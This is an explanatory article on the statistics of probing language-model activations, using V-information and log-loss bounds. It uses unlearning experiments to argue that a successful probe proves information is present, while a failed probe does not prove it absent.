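# Why a successful probe proves information is present and a failed probe does not prove it absent

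## Probes, predictive families and usable information

A neural language model computes its next word in layers. Each layer produces a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, for every word or word fragment in the text so far. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains on the activations, without changing the model, to predict a chosen label, such as a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or the right answer to a question. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given layer, including information that never appears in its output.

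The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied it to image classifiers. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The softmax function turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio compared such probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A low probe score is harder to interpret than a low temperature reading, because the information may be missing or this probe may have failed to find it.

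### A fact that a model was made to unlearn

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested several unlearned versions of Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B on questions about news articles. One question was in what year Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish (2005). A version unlearned with negative preference optimization, a method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, answered 2004, but a probe on the activations of layer 28, three layers below the last, produced 2005. With two other unlearning methods, the models' outputs began with 2001 and 2000, and the probe at layer 28 again produced 2005.

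The probe in this experiment starts as a copy of the model's output layer, which turns activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on 80% of the question–answer pairs and tested it on the other 20%. A single correct year could be luck, so the evidence has to come from scoring each prediction and averaging the scores over the held-out questions.

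Let X be the activations at layer 28 after the model has processed a question, and let Y be the right year. A probe f takes a particular activation vector x and returns f[x], which assigns a probability to each possible year; f[x](y) is the probability it assigns to year y. The probe's log loss on one question is −log f[x](y), where y is the right year. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the probe gives the right year a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if it gives 1/8, and 0 bits if it gives 1. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. Unlike accuracy, log loss distinguishes a 51% probability on the right year from a 99% probability, and it is high when the probe is confident and wrong.

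### V-entropy and V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure of information on this score. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an extractor may use, which one fixes before seeing the data. All linear probes on a layer form one such family; all networks with one hidden layer of a given width form another. Every member must also return a prediction when it receives no activations at all, a case they write as the null input ∅. They then define two entropies and take the difference:

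$$H_V(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$I_V(X\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid X)$$

The symbol 𝔼 is the average over the whole population of questions, not over a sample. The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that members of V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The first line is the conditional V-entropy, the lowest expected log loss when the predictor can use the activations. The second line is the V-entropy, the baseline loss without them. V-information is the V-entropy minus the conditional V-entropy.

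A probing experiment estimates these quantities in two steps. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains that training the probe approximates the infimum, and the loss on a separate test set approximates the expectation. Xu and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the error from using a finite sample, but it assumes that the best member of V on that sample has been found. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) points out that this is not guaranteed for families as large as language models, and researchers simply assume that the converged model is the best one.

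V-information also depends on what the best predictor in the family could do, which may differ greatly from what a deployed system does. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives a small example in which two systems carry the same one bit of V-information about a label, but one never errs and the other errs half the time. Another example would be a model that outputs 2004 after unlearning, even though a probe recovers 2005 from its activations.

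Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If some member of V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a member that outputs P for every activation vector and when there is no input. This condition keeps V-information from being negative. For any member f that predicts P without input, V contains an f′ that outputs P on every activation vector, so f′ has the same expected loss with the activations as f has without them. The lowest loss with the activations therefore cannot exceed the lowest loss without them, and V-information, the difference between the two, is zero or more.

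A linear probe meets the condition if it has a trainable bias b, because setting W to zero lets b alone determine the output. Without b it generally fails, since zero weights then allow only the uniform prediction. A family that fails the condition can give negative information. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, the activations are noise, and every member of the family can predict 1/2 without input but must assign probability 0.9 to one of the labels when given activations. The expected loss is 1 bit without the activations and ½ × 0.152 + ½ × 3.322 = 1.737 bits with them, so the "information" is −0.737 bits.

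### Four rows worked by hand

Suppose there are four equally frequent kinds of question, and the right year is always 2004 or 2005. Let Y be 0 for 2004 and 1 for 2005. Suppose also that the layer retains information about the year only in two units, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and that Y is 1 exactly when a and b differ.

The table compares three predictors. The first has no input and always predicts a probability of 1/2. The second is a linear probe with score s = ln 3 × (2a + 2b − 1), and the third adds a product term, giving s = ln 3 × (2a + 2b − 4ab − 1). In both probes, the probability of Y = 1 is 1/(1 + e^−s). Each cell gives the probability assigned to the correct label, then the log loss in bits.

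| a | b | Y | No input | Linear probe | Probe with product term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2; 1.000 | 3/4; 0.415 | 3/4; 0.415 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2; 1.000 | 3/4; 0.415 | 3/4; 0.415 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2; 1.000 | 3/4; 0.415 | 3/4; 0.415 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2; 1.000 | 1/28; 4.807 | 3/4; 0.415 |
| | | Mean loss | 1.000 | 1.513 | 0.415 |

Both labels are equally common, so the best constant prediction gives each a probability of 1/2, and the baseline V-entropy is 1 bit. The linear probe gives the right year the higher probability in three of the four rows, but its mean loss is worse than the baseline because it gives the right year a very low probability in the last row.

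No choice of weights brings a linear probe's average loss below 1 bit. An arbitrary linear probe has the score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and its loss on a row is log₂(1 + e^u), where u = s if the label is 0 and u = −s if the label is 1. Over the four rows, u takes the values c, −(w₂ + c), −(w₁ + c) and w₁ + w₂ + c, which add up to zero. Because log₂(1 + e^u) is convex (it curves upward), its average over these four values is at least its value at their average, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1. Setting w₁, w₂ and c to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. The conditional V-entropy of the linear family is therefore 1 bit and its V-information is 1 − 1 = 0, even though a linear probe can classify three of the four rows correctly.

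Replacing ln 3 in the third predictor with a larger number k changes the loss in every row to log₂(1 + e^−k). At k = 5 the loss is 0.0097 bits, and it falls toward zero as k grows. No member of the family with the product term reaches zero loss, but the infimum is zero, so the V-information for that family is 1 bit, even though the activations are the same as for the family without the product term.

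### Encrypted messages

Unit a in the table is in effect an encrypted copy of the label, and b is the key. Xu and colleagues motivate their measure with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because mutual information is the drop in uncertainty for an observer with unlimited computation, who can break the code. The messages may still be almost useless to the army's analysts, whose computation is limited.

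They illustrate this with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, when the public key is known to everyone. Given unlimited computation, the plain text and the encrypted text determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. If V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about the topic and the decrypted text has more, so decryption creates usable information. Computation cannot increase mutual information in this way, because a theorem called the data processing inequality states that no computation on X can raise the mutual information between X and Y. In the toy table, adding a layer that wrote the product ab into its own unit would raise the linear family's V-information from 0 bits to 1 and leave the mutual information at 1 bit.

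When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the linear probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they list, although no layer can hold more Shannon information about the image class than the layer before it. Hewitt and colleagues interpret this kind of result in terms of V-information, the information that a given family of predictors can use. In their view, the network gradually converts information into a form the probe can use, much as decryption does, and the probe measures how far that conversion has progressed.

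With unlearning, whether it makes sense to ask if a layer holds the answer depends on the measure of information. Every question in the stag-party example has one right answer, so the text of the question determines the answer, and the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be. The same is true of the activations at any layer that maps different questions to different vectors. Shannon mutual information would therefore be the same for the original model, the unlearned one, and a model that had never trained on the news. An unrestricted extractor could simply contain a list of all the questions and their answers, in which case the knowledge would be in the extractor. To make the question about the layer, V must be restricted, and the restriction must be chosen for reasons outside the experiment.

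### What carries over to a larger family

If every predictor in V also belongs to a second family U, then the conditional U-entropy is no higher than the conditional V-entropy, because the infimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Xu and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and it also holds for the no-input baseline.

Enlarging the predictive family V can reduce V-information, because the baseline entropy can fall by more than the conditional entropy. Suppose a binary label is 1 in three cases out of four, and one unit copies it exactly. Each predictor in V puts probability 0.9 on one label, either always the same one or whichever the unit indicates. The baseline is 0.75 × 0.152 + 0.25 × 3.322 = 0.944 bits and the conditional V-entropy is 0.152 bits, so the V-information is 0.792 bits. Adding a predictor that always puts probability 3/4 on label 1 lowers the baseline to 0.811 bits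 and leaves the conditional V-entropy unchanged, so the V-information falls to 0.659 bits.

This complication disappears for most probes. Xu and colleagues note that when the label is discrete, a predictive family with a softmax on top has a baseline equal to the Shannon entropy of the label. Linear probes with a trainable bias b therefore have the same baseline as deeper networks that end in the same way. With the baseline fixed, V-information cannot fall as the family grows, so a lower bound for V is also a lower bound for every larger family. If a linear probe extracts half a bit about the year, networks that include the linear probes as special cases can extract at least half a bit.

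An upper bound carries over only to smaller families. In the toy table, the linear family extracts zero bits, and adding one term raises that to the full bit. Xu and colleagues found a practical example in work on fairness, which aims to remove a sensitive attribute such as gender or age from a representation. They trained features to minimize the information that one family of predictors, which classify by weighted distance to known examples, could extract about the attribute. A small neural network from a different family still recovered the attribute, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

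Reisizadeh and colleagues report a similar-looking result for RMU, an unlearning method that shifts activations at chosen layers. Earlier linear probes had made RMU seem robust on a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, but their own probe, which generates a free-form answer, recovered substantial content. They call their probe a strictly stronger measure. It may well be the more thorough test, but monotonicity does not establish this, because the earlier probes predicted different labels, choosing among multiple-choice options instead of writing out an answer. The new probe also uses a copy of the model's output layer, which is itself a linear map followed by a softmax, applied one word at a time, so the gain cannot simply come from enlarging a linear family to a nonlinear one.

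### One witness or every member

The two kinds of bound have different logical forms:

$$\text{some } f\in V \text{ has } \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]\le H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-L \;\Longrightarrow\; I_V(X\to Y)\ge L$$

$$\text{every } f\in V \text{ has } \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]\ge H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-u \;\Longleftrightarrow\; I_V(X\to Y)\le u$$

One predictor is enough to prove a lower bound on the information its family extracts. The third predictor in the toy table has a loss of 0.415 bits, so its family extracts at least 1 − 0.415 = 0.585 bits, whether or not better weights exist. The linear probe has a loss of 1.513 bits, which gives a lower bound of −0.513. This bound is uninformative because usable information is never negative, and the probe gives no upper bound. The convexity argument showed that the linear family extracts nothing by covering all possible weights,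 without using that probe.

Published results on unlearning include claims that some probe can decode the information and claims that no probe can, but the evidence usually comes from particular probes. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports that linear probes work about as well after fine-tuning on random labels as before it. Those probes show that the information is still present. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for another method, with linear probe accuracy on the targeted facts at layer 20 falling from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is about chance. The paper adds that this does not prove the information absent, since it may persist in nonlinear form or at other layers. Even the narrower claim that no linear probe can decode it at layer 20 covers every possible linear probe, so the accuracy figure alone does not establish it.

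*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trains pairs of linear probes to estimate how much information the original and the unlearned model share about which texts belonged to the data to forget. The paper explains that this estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is a definite warning even if the true amount is higher. But it comes close to confusing the estimate with the true amount when it suggests that shared information approaching zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning. That might be right for the true amount, but not for the estimate, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any true value above it.

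The stag-party question also provides an example of a failed probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model against probes at several layers. The PARS model output 2012, and the probe at layer 28 produced a stray phrase about Silicon Valley. They count this as genuine erasure at both levels. But the probe result shows only that one trained decoder, at one layer, did not produce 2005, which leaves the other decoders in the same family untested. The broader scores also give reason for caution, because the PARS model still scored 40.1 in its ordinary output on the benchmark's knowledge questions about the articles, against 63.7 for the original model.

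## What a successful probe proves

### From a test score to a lower bound

Let f be any probe in the family V, well trained or not, and write L(f) for its expected log loss when it can use the activations. Adding and subtracting L(f) in the definition of V-information gives

$$I_V(X\to Y)=\big[H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-L(f)\big]+\big[L(f)-H_V(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The second bracket is the excess loss of f, which is how much higher its loss is than that of the best predictor in V. It is never negative, so the first bracket alone is a lower bound on the true value. Training failures, such as stopping too early or settling on poor weights, loosen the bound by exactly the excess loss but cannot push it above the true value.

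L(f) is an average over the whole population, and a researcher has only a sample. The training examples are no use for estimating it, because training picked f for its low loss on those very examples. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit 1,000 coin flips almost perfectly, and its training loss would suggest nearly a full bit of information about pure noise. The estimate needs n fresh examples, which the researcher draws independently from the population and keeps out of the training. Let L̂(f) be the mean loss on them, and suppose the loss on one example always lies within an interval of width R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample mean strays from the true mean, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

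$$I_V(X\to Y)\;\ge\; H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-\hat L(f)-R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Xu and colleagues' theorem limits how far an estimate of V-information can be too high or too low, with a margin that grows with the complexity of V, the family of allowed predictors. The lower bound doesn't need a margin that depends on complexity, because the test examples are used to evaluate only one predictor, which was fixed beforehand.

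Log loss has no upper limit, because a probe can give the true label a probability close to zero. Capping the probe's output probabilities limits the loss, provided V is the family of capped probes. Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no label never outputs a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Its loss lies between 0.152 and 3.322 bits, so R = 3.322 − 0.152 = 3.170 bits. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.170 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.123 bits. A mean test loss of 0.80 bits against a 1-bit baseline then proves, at 95% confidence, that V extracts at least 1 − 0.80 − 0.123 = 0.077 bits.

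A badly fitted baseline makes the information look larger than it is, because any no-input predictor has an expected loss at or above the V-entropy. A researcher who picks equal numbers of both labels knows that the baseline is 1 bit. One who draws 1,000 items at random and finds 500 of each label can say only, with 95% confidence, that the true share of each label is between 45.7% and 54.3%. The label's entropy is then at least 0.995 bits. A bound that relies on both estimates holds with 90% confidence, because their 5% risks of error add up.

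### 620 correct answers out of 1,000

Many papers report only accuracy. Suppose a probe gets 620 of 1,000 test items right, and the two labels are equally common. Each item scores 0 or 1, so R is 1 and the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.0387. The true accuracy is at least 58.1% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here, and an exact binomial calculation would give a lower bound of about 59.4%.

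Fano's inequality turns this into information. With two labels, the probe's prediction and the knowledge of whether it is wrong together determine the right label. The uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the prediction is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong. If e is the error rate, and is no more than one half, this gives

$$I(X;Y)\ge H(Y)-h(e),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

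An error rate of at most 41.9% gives h(e) ≤ 0.981, so the activations carry at least 1 − 0.981 = 0.019 bits of Shannon information about the label. The bound is this small because, near chance, it grows with the square of the distance from 50%, and the probe's accuracy was only 62%. With K labels, Fano's inequality also subtracts e log₂(K − 1). The bound does not necessarily apply to V-information for the probe's own family. In the toy table, the linear probe classified three-quarters of the rows correctly, but its family had zero V-information.

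The bound also depends on the label's entropy. If 62% of the population had label 1, a probe that always answered 1 would also get about 620 right without reading the activations. The entropy of that label is 0.958 bits, so Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.958 − 0.981 = −0.023 bits, which proves nothing. The bound would be 0.019 bits only if the labels were wrongly assumed to be balanced.

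### Reused, repeated and clustered test items

If the researcher trained 100 probes, scored them all on the same 1,000 items and reported only the best, with 620 correct, part of that 62% may be luck. The best of 100 probes that guessed independently would typically score about 54%. For the accuracy bounds on all 100 probes to hold at once, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/100. The margin becomes √(ln 2,000 / 2,000) = 0.0616, which lowers the floor on accuracy from 58.1% to 55.8% and cuts the certified information by about half, to 0.0098 bits. Researchers can easily train this many probes, since three regularization settings at each of 32 layers already make 96. The correction also assumes that the list of candidates did not depend on the test scores. If the researcher instead chooses the winner on a separate validation set and scores it once on untouched test items, no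 correction is needed, and a score of 620 again gives a floor of 58.1%.

Leakage between training and test data can inflate a probe's test accuracy. If 240 of the 1,000 test items repeat training items that the probe has memorized, and it guesses on the other 760 with a 50% chance of being right, it will get about 240 + 380 = 620 right. Its test accuracy will be about 62%, although its accuracy on new items is 50%.

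Items can also depend on one another without being repeats. Suppose the test set has 20 questions about each of 50 people, and the probe tends to get all of a person's questions right or all of them wrong. The independent units are then the 50 people, so we apply Hoeffding's inequality to their 50 average scores. The margin is 17.3 percentage points, which lowers the floor to 44.7%, below chance.

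Labels may correlate with how the researcher assembled the data. If every text with label 1 came from one newspaper and every text with label 0 from another, a probe could succeed by recognizing house style. The lower bound would still hold for that collection, because V can predict the label from the activations there. But it would not hold for a collection in which both newspapers supplied both labels, and the probe's success would be poor evidence that the model had retained any information about the articles.

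The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) read a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning and predict whether copying that state into another run (patching) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions in the chain than at late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. The real probes had a higher AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The average difference was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had detected more than position.

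### What the probe learns by itself

Even a flawless lower bound does not show whether the model had learned the label or the probe learned it during training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang assigned them after it was trained. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

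| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 92.8% result is good evidence that information can be extracted from the activations. The word can be identified from its activations, and the probe has enough capacity to memorize the word-tag pairs in its training data. The probe therefore gets the word's identity from the model but supplies the tag itself. As Hewitt and Liang note, if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

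Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on real tags with ELMo's second layer than with its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and is commonly used to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

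Two papers dispute what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution to that task is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, contradicting the paper's other results. This second objection is sound, because the probe relies on the model to identify each word.

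Control tasks are still standard advice. Selectivity compares how well one kind of probe, with a given amount of data, learns the real task and the control task. A large gap makes it unlikely that the probe earned its real score by memorizing words, but the representation may still contain only features from which the probe worked out the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes a little too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

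The same doubt applies to unlearning. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* finds that linear probes on the hidden features of classifiers recover close to the original accuracy after unlearning. But a probe for forgotten classes has to train on labelled examples of those classes, and features the network learned for other classes may be enough to separate them. We therefore need to compare the recovered accuracy with that of a probe on a network that was never trained on the forgotten classes.

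### Testing on independent facts

A researcher can avoid much of this ambiguity by training on some facts and testing on others that the training facts don't help predict. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests unlearning this way. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole unlearned model instead of training a probe on frozen activations, so their result concerns the model's weights rather than one layer. Fine-tuning still raises the same question as probing, which is whether the information was already in the model or was learned during the new training.

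In one experiment, researchers split each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions. They made Llama 3 (8B) unlearn all five, then retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Retraining may undo a general habit of withholding answers, but it cannot teach the model the answers in the fifth part if the facts really are independent. Unlearning used plain text and the later test used multiple-choice questions, so the model could not pass merely by avoiding one format.

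Deeb and Roger reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tested, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information. For invented birthdays learned in a separate fine-tuning stage, two of the three methods gave rates below 35%.

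The recovery rate does not subtract chance accuracy, which is 25% with four answer options. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 61.6%, which is about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. The effect is larger at low recovery rates. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored 90% or more, that would be a recovery rate of 31% to 35%.

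Deeb and Roger also used the held-out questions to choose which results to report. They tried six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six epochs (passes through the training data), and reported the best results. With 157 questions, allowing for all 36 combinations widens the Hoeffding margin from 9.8 to 14.5 percentage points. Their clearest result came from a stress test in which they taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, a gain too large for the wider margin to explain.

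### An audit with membership probes

In a March 2026 audit, Goel and colleagues trained probes to predict a different label, whether a text belonged to the forget set, which is the data the model was meant to unlearn. They trained a linear probe on every layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models after unlearning, and scored it by AUROC on held-out texts. They used two benchmarks, TOFU, which consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors, and MUSE, which uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. They report that membership remained linearly decodable after all the major unlearning methods, but they show the AUROC values for Llama on TOFU only in a plot.

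To connect the probe's errors with information, the paper cites a version of Fano's inequality that is too weak. In that version, the error rate is at least (H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2)/log 2, where Z is the activations. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most log 2, so this bound is never above zero and every error rate satisfies it. The paper's conclusion that a low error rate implies information is correct, but it requires the sharper form of the inequality, which uses h(e), the binary entropy of the error rate. That form needs an error rate rather than an AUROC, but with balanced labels, a true AUROC of A guarantees that some threshold reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − √((1 − A)/2). An AUROC of 0.9 would guarantee 77.6% accuracy and 0.23 bits of information about the label.

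The audit reports how much membership information the two models share at the last layer, called residual knowledge. For Llama on TOFU, this was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and 0.08 bits after RMU. The paired probes train with a penalty for disagreement, and their estimate is a lower bound only if training drives the disagreement to zero. If some remains, a good probe on the original model can make up for a useless one on the unlearned model. For example, losses of 0.18 and 1 bit average 0.59, which would give a score of 0.41 bits even though the second probe had extracted nothing.

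The audit's published numbers are also inconsistent. Its decomposition splits the information about membership in the original model into "unlearned knowledge" and residual knowledge, so their sum should not depend on the unlearning method if every method started from the same model and texts. For Llama, however, the sum ranges from 0.22 + 0.41 = 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.81 + 0.08 = 0.89 bits for RMU. The 0.26-bit difference is more than three times the residual figure for RMU.

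A difference between the two sets of texts could make membership easy to predict, whatever the model remembered. Goel and colleagues have one good piece of evidence against this on TOFU, where models retrained without the forget set scored only 0.002 to 0.003 bits of residual knowledge. If style or subject matter revealed membership, probes should have found the same clues in the retrained models. The audit gives no such baseline for MUSE, so a difference between the texts could still explain the MUSE results.

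The TOFU result for the original model is puzzling because that model trained on both the authors to be forgotten and those to be kept, with nothing to mark which were which. A probe on it can therefore use only the content of the question, and the label works much like one of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, attached to authors instead of words. The probe could succeed by memorizing these tags if questions about the same author appeared in both its training and test data, and the audit does not state whether they did. But memorizing names should also work on the retrained models, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.002 bits measured there. Perhaps training on an author makes the name easier for a linear probe to pick out. Putting all of an author's questions in either the training or the test data would help settle this, as would a control run that labels authors at random.

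Unlearning may also leave detectable traces of its own. *Unlearning Isn’t Invisible* (2025) reports that classifiers can tell whether a model has undergone unlearning with over 90% accuracy, even from its responses to unrelated inputs, and traces the signal to intermediate activations. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to infer what a model has unlearned even when the knowledge itself cannot be retrieved. A membership probe on an unlearned model could therefore succeed by detecting traces of unlearning. Goel and colleagues find that residual knowledge correlates with the success of attacks that reverse unlearning, at 0.60 for fine-tuning attacks on Llama, so the score probably tracks something of practical importance. But it measures information about membership, and only a test like Deeb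 and Roger's, which uses the facts themselves as labels, measures information about an author's life.

When a claim is about the influence of the training data, membership is the right label. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership attacks to compute a lower bound on ε, a parameter that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from one trained without the forgotten data. Several methods without formal guarantees, including fine-tuning on the data to be kept, had large lower bounds, which is evidence of poor unlearning. Methods with proven guarantees had very small lower bounds. These are consistent with the guarantees, but only the proofs limit ε from above.

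## What a failed probe leaves open

### Three sources of excess loss

A probe can perform at chance even when the layer contains all the information needed to determine the label. The predictive family may contain no good predictor, there may be too little training data to identify one, or the training procedure may not find the best predictor in the family.

To separate these causes, let f̂ be the trained probe, and let f_n be the member of V with the lowest average loss on the n training examples. Let H(Y | X) be the Shannon conditional entropy, which is the lowest expected loss that any predictor whatsoever could reach. Then

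$$L(\hat f)-H(Y\mid X)=\underbrace{\big[H_V(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{family too weak}}+\underbrace{\big[L(f_n)-H_V(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{too little data}}+\underbrace{\big[L(\hat f)-L(f_n)\big]}_{\text{training fell short}}$$

The terms that appear twice cancel, so the identity holds for every probe. The last two brackets add up to the probe's excess loss over the best predictor in V. The first two brackets are never negative, but the third can be negative because a probe that stops training early sometimes predicts new examples better than f_n does.

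Showing that no predictor in V can decode the label requires ruling out the second and third brackets as the cause of the failure. The stronger claim that the layer holds no information about the label requires ruling out the first bracket as well.

All three failures can occur with the label from the earlier toy table, the exclusive-or of two activation bits a and b, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. The four combinations of bits are equally frequent and determine the label, so H(Y | X) is zero. A linear probe fails here because of its family, since no linear probe has an expected loss below 1 bit.

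A network with two hidden units does better. Each unit outputs max(0, w₁a + w₂b + c), where w₁, w₂ and c are trainable. If one unit outputs max(0, a + b) and the other max(0, a + b − 1), the first minus twice the second equals the exclusive-or of a and b. If the network also keeps its output probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the best network in the family has a loss of 0.152 bits on every row.

This network can still fail for lack of data. Eight random training examples miss at least one of the four combinations with probability 4 × (3/4)⁸ − 6 × (1/2)⁸ + 4 × (1/4)⁸ = 38%. If the row with a = b = 1 is missing, the network can fit the other three perfectly by predicting 1 whenever either bit is 1. It then gives the right label a probability of only 0.1 on the missing row, so its expected loss is (3 × 0.152 + 3.322)/4 = 0.944 bits.

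Training can also fail when the data are complete. Suppose every c starts at zero, and each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative. With probability 1/4, both of a hidden unit's weights start negative, so the unit outputs zero on every row. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but there is no such direction for this unit's weights, so the unit never changes. With probability 1/16, both units start this way and the network keeps predicting 1/2 for every row. With probability 6/16, only one unit starts this way, and the other cannot compute the exclusive-or alone. A training run therefore fails with probability at least 7/16.

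| Probe | Family too weak | Too little data | Training fell short | Expected loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all rows in the data, fully trained | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Network, one row missing, fully trained | 0.152 | 0.792 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.152 |
| Network, all rows in the data, both units dead | 0.152 | 0 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### What training and test loss reveal

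A probing experiment measures the probe's training loss and test loss, and the test loss approximates L(f̂). It does not measure H(Y | X), H_V(Y | X) or L(f_n), so it cannot determine the values of the bracketed terms.

The two measured losses give some guidance about why a probe failed. In the second row of the table, the training loss is low and the expected loss is high, so the probe learned something about its sample that does not hold for the population, and more data should help. In the first and third rows, both losses are 1 bit, so they cannot distinguish a family that is too weak from training that got stuck. Retraining from new random starts might fix the network, since both units work in 9 of 16 starts. If every restart fails, either explanation remains possible. The researcher can also run the same training procedure on labels generated by a random member of V. If it fails on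 those too, the procedure is at fault.

A large gap between training and test loss can also mislead. Suppose the layer has 4,094 further units that contain only noise, and the researcher trains a linear probe on 1,000 examples. The probe can use the noise to fit the training labels almost perfectly, but it will do no better than chance on new examples. This looks like the second row of the table. But more data would only bring the probe's expected loss down to 1 bit, because the linear family is too weak.

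A high training loss would be good evidence against the whole probe family V if it were the empirical minimum, the lowest average loss that any member reaches on the sample. If the best-fitting member barely beat the baseline on the data used to fit it, the family would probably extract little information from new data. But a researcher observes only the loss of the probe that training found, which may be far above that minimum.

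### A fresh probe on the same data

In one example from fairness research, only the training differed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to classify tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a second network, the adversary, predicted the protected attribute from that vector. Each training step adjusted the adversary to improve its predictions and the encoder to make them worse.

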